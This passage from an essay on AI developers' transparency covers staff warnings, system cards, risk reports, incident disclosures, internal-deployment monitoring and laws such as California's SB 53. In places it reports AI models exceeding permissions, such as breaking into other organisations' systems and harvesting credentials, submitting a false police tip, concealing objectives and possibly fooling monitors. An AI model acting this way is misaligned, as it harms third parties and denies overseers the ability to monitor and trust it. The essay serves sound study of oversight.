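- not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding shares;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

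The signatories limited the last commitment. Once a good anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first.

Some of this has happened, though the letter was not the only pressure. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also raised the secrecy agreements with Altman. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, which promises protection from retaliation and treats AI safety as its own category (*Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier companies. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, when four of the six major companies had still not published theirs, according to AIWI. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, had answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted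 that OpenAI had not committed to publishing how it resolved the reports it received. California and the European Union now have whistleblower protections in their AI safety rules (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

Other employees have resigned in public. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Outsiders could compare this specific complaint with a public promise, because OpenAI had, according to Lawfare, pledged the team 20% of its computing resources. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after he left.

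Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards work at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". He described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but NE Herald's *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* noted that he cited no particular incident or decision. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) described his letter as more a moral resignation than a whistleblower's report.

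Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers' own staff sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. He said that senior people expressed fear in private but chose more sensible-sounding words for the press. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he added that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make it do so.

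Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers then agreed with much of the post. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior employees were, the more they worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a measurement, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, and it was not unusual. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI. The public learned from Hubinger that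 the person in charge of the problem at a leading developer shared this concern.

The three resignations drew audiences of very different sizes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and about a million in two days for Sharma's. Coxon's had passed 150 million by September 10, according to Fortune (2026). Leike's complaint was the easiest to check, but his post had about a twenty-fifth as many views as Coxon's. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon, and that a claim can seem more plausible because people keep seeing it. A large audience is therefore no evidence that a warning is true, but it can move politicians. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

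These warnings partly meet the moral demand, because they tell people what insiders believe. They are much less useful to an expert looking for errors or an official planning defences. Axios, which urged members of Congress to pay attention, admitted that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Fortune's reporter complained that they left the public anxious and unsure what to do. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that Willison (2026) describes, at least made a definite request. Its 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development.

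### Does imposing a risk create a duty to inform?

The moral argument is that developers must tell everyone about a grave risk because they expose everyone to it. This inference needs more support than it usually gets. If imposing the risk is wrong, the developer's duty is to stop. A man who stores explosives in a block of flats does not make this acceptable by putting up a notice. If the risk is small enough to be acceptable, it is unclear why developers owe anyone a warning, since drivers don't warn every pedestrian they pass.

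One argument for openness compares it to medicine, where doctors explain the risks of an operation so that the patient can refuse it. Nobody can individually refuse to live in a world with superintelligence, so information about its risks is useful only if people can refuse together, through elections, laws or courts. The comparison gives the public a claim to know early enough to act, but a weaker one than a patient's, because no single person's objection is decisive.

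Saunders's essay gives a better argument for disclosure, based on the principle that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits outweigh it. Saunders suggests that benefits ten times as large as the harms might be enough, and that people without a stake must review the calculation. A developer can't meet that standard in private, so its duty to justify the risk includes a duty to disclose, even if it sincerely believes its models are safe. However, it owes full disclosure to competent reviewers, and the public may be entitled only to the reviewers' conclusions and reasons. Anyone who wants every test result published needs a further argument, such as the one about mistakes.

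### Does candour excuse going ahead?

Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best. Marks explained that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would take their place. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, answered Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In Newport's view, an honest admission makes the conduct look worse, because the people responsible can no longer plead ignorance.

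The excuse depends on facts about the race, and being honest about the danger does not make those facts true. Stopping might hand the lead to someone worse, or every company might be making the same excuse, so that they all keep building something most of them would rather delay. Saunders proposes that a company that says it must race test this by checking how close its rivals are, asking how much worse it would be if they won, seriously trying to negotiate, and writing down in advance when it would stop. Coxon thinks the Hugging Face attack has made an agreement between American companies more achievable, and calls it hubris for a private company to accept the race without being extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

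Candour helps because outsiders can test a justification only if they know what it is, but it gives them no power over the decision. Pachocki's essay warning against scaling up at full speed came out on September 6, 2026. Two days later, Nolan reports, OpenAI told journalists that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. People who followed both announcements knew what the company feared and what it was building, but they could not make it wait.

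## What developers could disclose, in what form and to whom

A developer that wants to be candid still has to decide what to publish. A warning from its chief executive, a table of test scores and an account of a security breach provide different information, and a company can disclose one freely while withholding another. Anthropic has published something in nearly every form, which is why many of the examples concern it.

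### Test results and safety frameworks

Outsiders can learn from a system card what a model could do when its developer tested it. Because developers often report scores on the same public tests, outsiders can also compare models and spot sudden jumps. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) singles out RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of research and programming tasks that forecasters use to judge how close AI is to automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind routinely report such scores when they release a leading model. The scores become less useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

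A system card usually accompanies a release, so a developer can use a model in its own research for months before publishing a card. Each card also describes a single model and can miss a trend. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. Still, someone who read only the card would have missed the statement to investors, which was the more important of the two.

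A safety framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. According to Zinner, Anthropic's threshold can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power. This threshold is precise enough to argue about, but a framework doesn't show how close the company is to meeting it.

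Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary, and the company can rewrite it. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Anthropic publishes the old versions with the changes marked, so readers can at least see when a promise has become weaker.

Anthropic also publishes a list of dated safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal. A dated goal is easier to check than a general promise, though here Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

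### Risk reports and safety cases

A risk report brings together evidence that is otherwise spread across the system cards of many models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Readers can compare it with earlier reports. Webull reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and said it had seen models take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

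A rating such as "low" doesn't specify how low the risk is, and redactions remove further detail. One of Anthropic's earlier risk reports lists the ways the company monitors its models, but the company has removed an entire appendix. Still, a company can use such reports to publish unflattering findings. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) described an Anthropic risk assessment in which two models had, in certain tests, knowingly given small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons. Outsiders can also consult METR's 2026 report on the risk of losing control of AI, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

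An outsider who reads a safety case learns exactly why the company thinks a system is safe, but may never learn about evidence that didn't fit the argument. Full public safety cases are harder to find than system cards or frameworks. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is structured somewhat like a safety case and sets out a formal model of how misalignment risk could arise.

Some people who want more transparency, including the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, don't want safety cases to be the main form of it. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Redwood argues that a researcher writing a safety case has to argue that the model is safe, which is a bad frame of mind for noticing that it isn't. Redwood also thinks the company would very likely go ahead even if the argument failed, so there would be pressure to make the document as flattering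 as possible. It concedes that the same pressure would affect a risk report, but the person writing one would at least have the job of setting out the strongest evidence on both sides.

The essay also notes that experts disagree widely about the danger from powerful AI. Those who reject a safety case's assumptions have little use for its conclusion, but people on every side can use evidence. Redwood wants risk reports to cover dangerous incidents, whether the company kept its commitments, what its employees expect to happen, and which dangers nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The reports need not give an overall level of risk. Redwood thinks it would not be enough to check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, because the frameworks are weak and vague.

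The essay itself raises the objection that risk reports demand too little of developers, who should instead have to show that it is safe to go ahead. The evidence will probably be thin, and a company can hide damaging evidence or avoid looking for it. If the company has to make a safety case, thin evidence means that it has failed and should stop, whereas in a risk report the same evidence can look like a lack of any compelling reason to worry.

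Redwood agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers. However, it expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to trigger strong action. It suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for outsiders to criticise, and should say so when it can no longer make a convincing one. A reader of the essay doubted that renaming the document would make its writers any more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

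The reader has a point, since the same employees might write either document for the same employer. Redwood's better answer is that, ideally, an independent team with the same access as an employee would compile the report. The burden-of-proof objection is strongest where somebody has the power to refuse permission. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers should show how they had reduced catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with the authority to act. A safety case would be useful to such an agency, because it could stop a company that failed to make one. The evidence is more useful to members of the public, since they can't stop a company themselves.

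### Incidents

Accounts of incidents show how safeguards fail. In its share prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. Outsiders can learn a good deal from this sequence of events. Anthropic also said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, but outsiders would need the company's logs to check this.

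A list of incidents doesn't show how often incidents happen unless the developer also reports how many times its models ran without one. The list also omits any incidents the developer didn't notice. A company with a long list might have more dangerous models than its rivals, or it might just be better at detecting incidents.

Incidents that affect other people are the easiest to confirm. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. If a model tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers and failed, nobody outside the company would know. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of models breaking into other organisations' systems, but Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what goes wrong inside the company as well.

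### Models at work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues, four researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley, propose a disclosure scheme for internal deployment. It covers any model whose work shapes the developer's own research, training or core computer systems, even if customers can use the same model. A misaligned model in that position could distort safety research or corrupt its successors' training data. They sort the questions a developer should answer into four categories.

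| Category | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? What share of the computing power used to run models goes to internal ones? |
| Usage | What tasks do the models perform? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? |
| Safeguards | How does the company monitor the models? Has it tested whether a model can consistently fool the monitors? |
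| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access, and what will the company do if a model behaves worryingly? |

Companies have reason to resist some of these disclosures. If a developer revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to AI research, competitors would learn about its strategy and might race harder. The paper proposes publishing only general or relative figures and giving the exact ones to regulators or outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. A developer could briefly delay disclosing other details, such as how a new model relates to older ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies already reveal some of this information. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, and OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run.

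Safeguards are riskier to disclose, because a detailed description of a monitoring system could help a hacker or a misaligned model get around it. According to the paper, a company can usually describe how it shapes a model's behaviour in training without much danger, but it should show the specific systems that catch bad behaviour only to trusted outsiders. Showing them to someone can be worth the risk. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

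Disclosure about governance could backfire. A company that has to publish its failings might stop looking for them, or excuse its weak rules by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. One reply is that outside reviewers can keep their findings confidential, although this won't stop a regulator from disliking what it sees.

As for cost, they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company draws up an inventory of its internal models. After that, it could reuse material from its system cards and from the confidential summaries that California's law already requires. They didn't estimate the staff time involved, so the claim that later reports would be cheap is plausible but untested. They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its models. For companies that want to begin with less, they put four questions first:

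- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it use?
- What proportion of the changes to its system for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is particularly good because its answer is a number that a company could track each quarter. A falling proportion would mean that people were checking less of the process that produces the next model.

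The paper acknowledges that people without access to the company would find any of these answers hard to verify. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since people could later hold a written statement against them. That risk deters developers only if someone is likely to find out eventually that a statement was misleading.

### Forecasts and estimates of catastrophe

Executives' guesses about whether AI will destroy humanity attract much more attention than figures like these. Dario Amodei has put the chance at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). His estimate shows that the head of a leading developer takes the danger seriously, but not when he expects the catastrophe, what would cause it, or how much Anthropic's own work adds to the risk. Two people who both say 20% may have quite different scenarios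 in mind.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If that is right, it is a mistake to ask leaders for a single percentage. They could instead give one estimate for a world in which companies continue at their present speed and another for one in which they slow down. Voters would learn more about what to do from the difference between the two than from either number alone, even though both would still be guesses.

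Forecasts of what models will be able to do are more useful, because people can eventually compare them with events. OpenAI at least gave a date when it said it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The forecasts that companies use to make their own decisions would be more useful still, but companies often keep these secret. Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based that decision on expectations about future models but, as Zinner notes, did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

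### Warnings to investors

Anthropic made that announcement in its prospectus, a document describing risks to potential investors that companies must file if they want to sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's first public version, filed on October 26, 2026, had 93 pages about risks out of 335, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The prospectus of SpaceX, another AI developer, had 38 out of more than 250.

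In the filing, Anthropic reported concerns "within our organization" and elsewhere that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and conceded that its own safeguards were incomplete and that people had got around them. Nolan picks out several less familiar warnings:

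- Anthropic's models increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models.
- The models have become better at concealing their objectives, and the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- The whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

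The amendments were at least as informative. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. In the same amendment, it disclosed that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. By November 10 it had decided that the threshold was met, which it disclosed in the third version of a paragraph in its share prospectus. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the web page for its safety framework.

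Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so it has a strong reason to mention anything that might go wrong. It has much less reason to say how likely each thing is. A prospectus also presents every danger as a risk to the business. Anthropic, for instance, told investors that AI might progress faster than the company could evaluate new models or make them safe, and that this could adversely affect its business. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had earlier mocked this kind of disclosure with an invented risk factor offering no guarantee that the company's products would not bring about "the collapse of civilization". The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

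Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Mills called its warnings the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), objected that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played the danger down. The key sentence begins "Concerns have been raised", which leaves unclear whether Anthropic shares them. Mills and Mowshowitz both have a case, since ordinary companies don't write like this, but Amodei and Evan Hubinger have said more alarming things under their own names.

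Only publicly traded developers, such as Meta and Google's parent company, have to publish such a document. These two companies already report their risks to investors regularly.

### Different detail for different readers

Most worries about trade secrets and security have prompted the same proposal, that developers give different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get a summary, regulators would get the details, and auditors would see the raw evidence but have to keep it confidential. Charnock and colleagues recommend a version of this, with a general public report and fuller private ones for regulators and independent evaluators.

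Suppose a developer finds that its newest internal model is much better at AI research, and that its models are now improving about twice as fast. The developer should tell the public that this has happened, roughly how large and how certain the effect is, whether it crosses the developer's own threshold, and what the developer will do about it. That would be enough for a voter or a journalist to know that something important had changed.

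A regulator would need more information than the public because it has to decide whether to intervene. The company could send it test scores over time, the share of computing power that goes to internal models, how long those models work unsupervised, how much of their work people check, and the company's forecast for the next year. Most of this would help a competitor, so the regulator would keep it private.

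To check the speed-up a company reports, an auditor would need the original test results, the models' activity logs, records of staffing and computing power, and private conversations with researchers. The auditor could then recalculate the speed-up and check whether it came from AI or from hiring more people and buying more chips.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read the private version and other confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's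 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

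That may well be true, but people who can't see the evidence can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient. Redwood proposes that each company publish its redaction rules in advance. These rules would mainly protect intellectual property that has little to do with risk, and information that is dangerous in itself. Publicly named independent reviewers would then say whether the company had followed its rules and whether it had removed important evidence of danger. METR had some of these powers. It could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

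Redwood's rules would work well for a trade secret that has little bearing on safety. They are harder to apply to AI research, where a method that makes progress much faster may be both a company's most valuable secret and the best evidence that the danger is growing. In such cases the public has to rely on the auditor. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information before publication.

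## The view that disclosure should be required by law and checked by outsiders

Anthropic let METR's evaluators study its research in October 2026 and decided which evidence they could publish. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it, but they can't examine it unless Anthropic agrees to show it to them. Supporters of mandatory disclosure don't think a company should have that choice when the subject is catastrophic risk. They want governments to set a minimum that every leading developer must disclose, and an independent party to check the disclosures.

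### Why promises may be too weak

A company can rewrite or abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which may be just when the public most needs the information. A company that discloses a danger can also lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet about the same one. A law requiring both to report it removes that disadvantage. California's legislators also said that publishing safety frameworks had become normal among the major developers, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

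Disclosure sometimes spreads without a law. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded twelve days later with Anthropic's figures, which included three models it had not released. Laboratories had long treated loss curves as some of their most sensitive secrets, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. Outsiders learned something valuable, but only because two companies chose to share it, and no other developer was required to do the same.

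One argument for disclosure laws is that they would give legislators evidence they need. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof of danger, they may act too late. A disclosure law is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence before anyone has to decide on stricter rules. Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly describes California's approach as a way to prepare for later regulation without freezing the technology.

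The idea appeals to some people who generally distrust regulation. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument depends on having time to learn from the evidence and on legislators acting on it.

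### Three years of voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to AI safeguards with President Biden's White House. Some of the pledges called for outsiders to examine the companies' systems, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the pledges didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

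Biden also issued an executive order in 2023 that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). The order had introduced a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used to train a model, and American legislators have reused that number since.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies from several countries promised to write and publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 20 signatories. It compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and places the Seoul commitments among the least demanding. Even so, one outside tracker gave every signatory except Anthropic a C or worse for how well it kept them.

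California tried to go much further with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and would have exposed them to liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and governments and independent experts would check their claims. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, within weeks to carry out the recommendations. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the new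 focus on transparency partly to the fight over the earlier bill.

The federal government kept to voluntary arrangements, although Mythos Preview made it less comfortable with them. In May 2026 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let officials evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered some form of government review before release, but the order it issued in June made participation voluntary. In August, officials went over a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, as Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported. Government evaluations are less reassuring to outsiders who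 can't find out what they test for.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for legislation later.

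The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they then agreed to. By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

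Three years after the first pledges, the companies have at least promised to hire auditors by a certain date. But each company will choose its own auditor, and it need not have standards for the auditor to apply until a month after that date. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### What California's law requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (small calculations, such as multiplications). Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

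The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
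- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere and lawful activities of the federal government. The harm must also come from one incident, so a model that contributed to hundreds of separate deaths would fall outside the definition.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that broke its own framework previously risked only embarrassment, but the state's attorney general can now sue it. The company still writes the framework itself,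 however, and could avoid a lawsuit by promising little.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

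The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. These rules are close to what Redwood Research wanted for risk reports, except that no independent reviewer has to confirm that the redactions were justified.

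Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The office accepts them confidentially, along with reports of critical safety incidents, through a page provided by its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

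A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring. That counts without an injury if it materially raises catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

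Many near misses therefore go unreported. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, there was no sign that anyone had been hurt, so these rules would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in that particular way. From 2027 the office must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it can review only the incidents it is told about.

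Employees may catch some of what the definition misses. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve breaking any law, which addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to address the problem, but it doesn't give the same protection to employees who go to a newspaper, which the letter proposed allowing as a last resort.

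The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies would probably worry more about a public lawsuit over misleading safety claims than about the fine.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

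Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two have largely followed it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. An early version, as Lawfare described it, would have required developers to have "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster and let the state sue those without them. As amended in March 2026, the act uses California's definition of who is covered. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Illinois had passed SB 315 almost unanimously despite Trump's threats against states that regulate AI.

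The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate and secure them, reduce risks and report incidents. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Companies can sign the Code to show how they will comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, which a developer can contest |
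| Outside assessment | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, as in California | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mostly through a separate EU directive |

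The European rules also cover a wider range of harms than the American ones. CSIS notes that a serious incident under the EU rules can be a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to the environment.

People who want verification care most about outside assessment. California legislators added a requirement for independent assessors to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition. The European Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified experts. California therefore relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It can sue over a false statement, but it has no routine way of discovering one. Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to let someone independent check their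 work.

Legislators are still copying and altering these laws. A Massachusetts bill closely follows California's. A Michigan bill would require outside evaluation and cover some models that cost as little as $5 million in computation to develop, if their developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. A bipartisan group in the U.S. House has drafted the Great American AI Act, which would write California's definition of a frontier model into federal law.

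Developers sometimes offer outsiders more access than any state demands. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. This is about as much access as a legislator could ask for, but Anthropic can end it because the scheme is voluntary.

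### Putting SB 53 into practice

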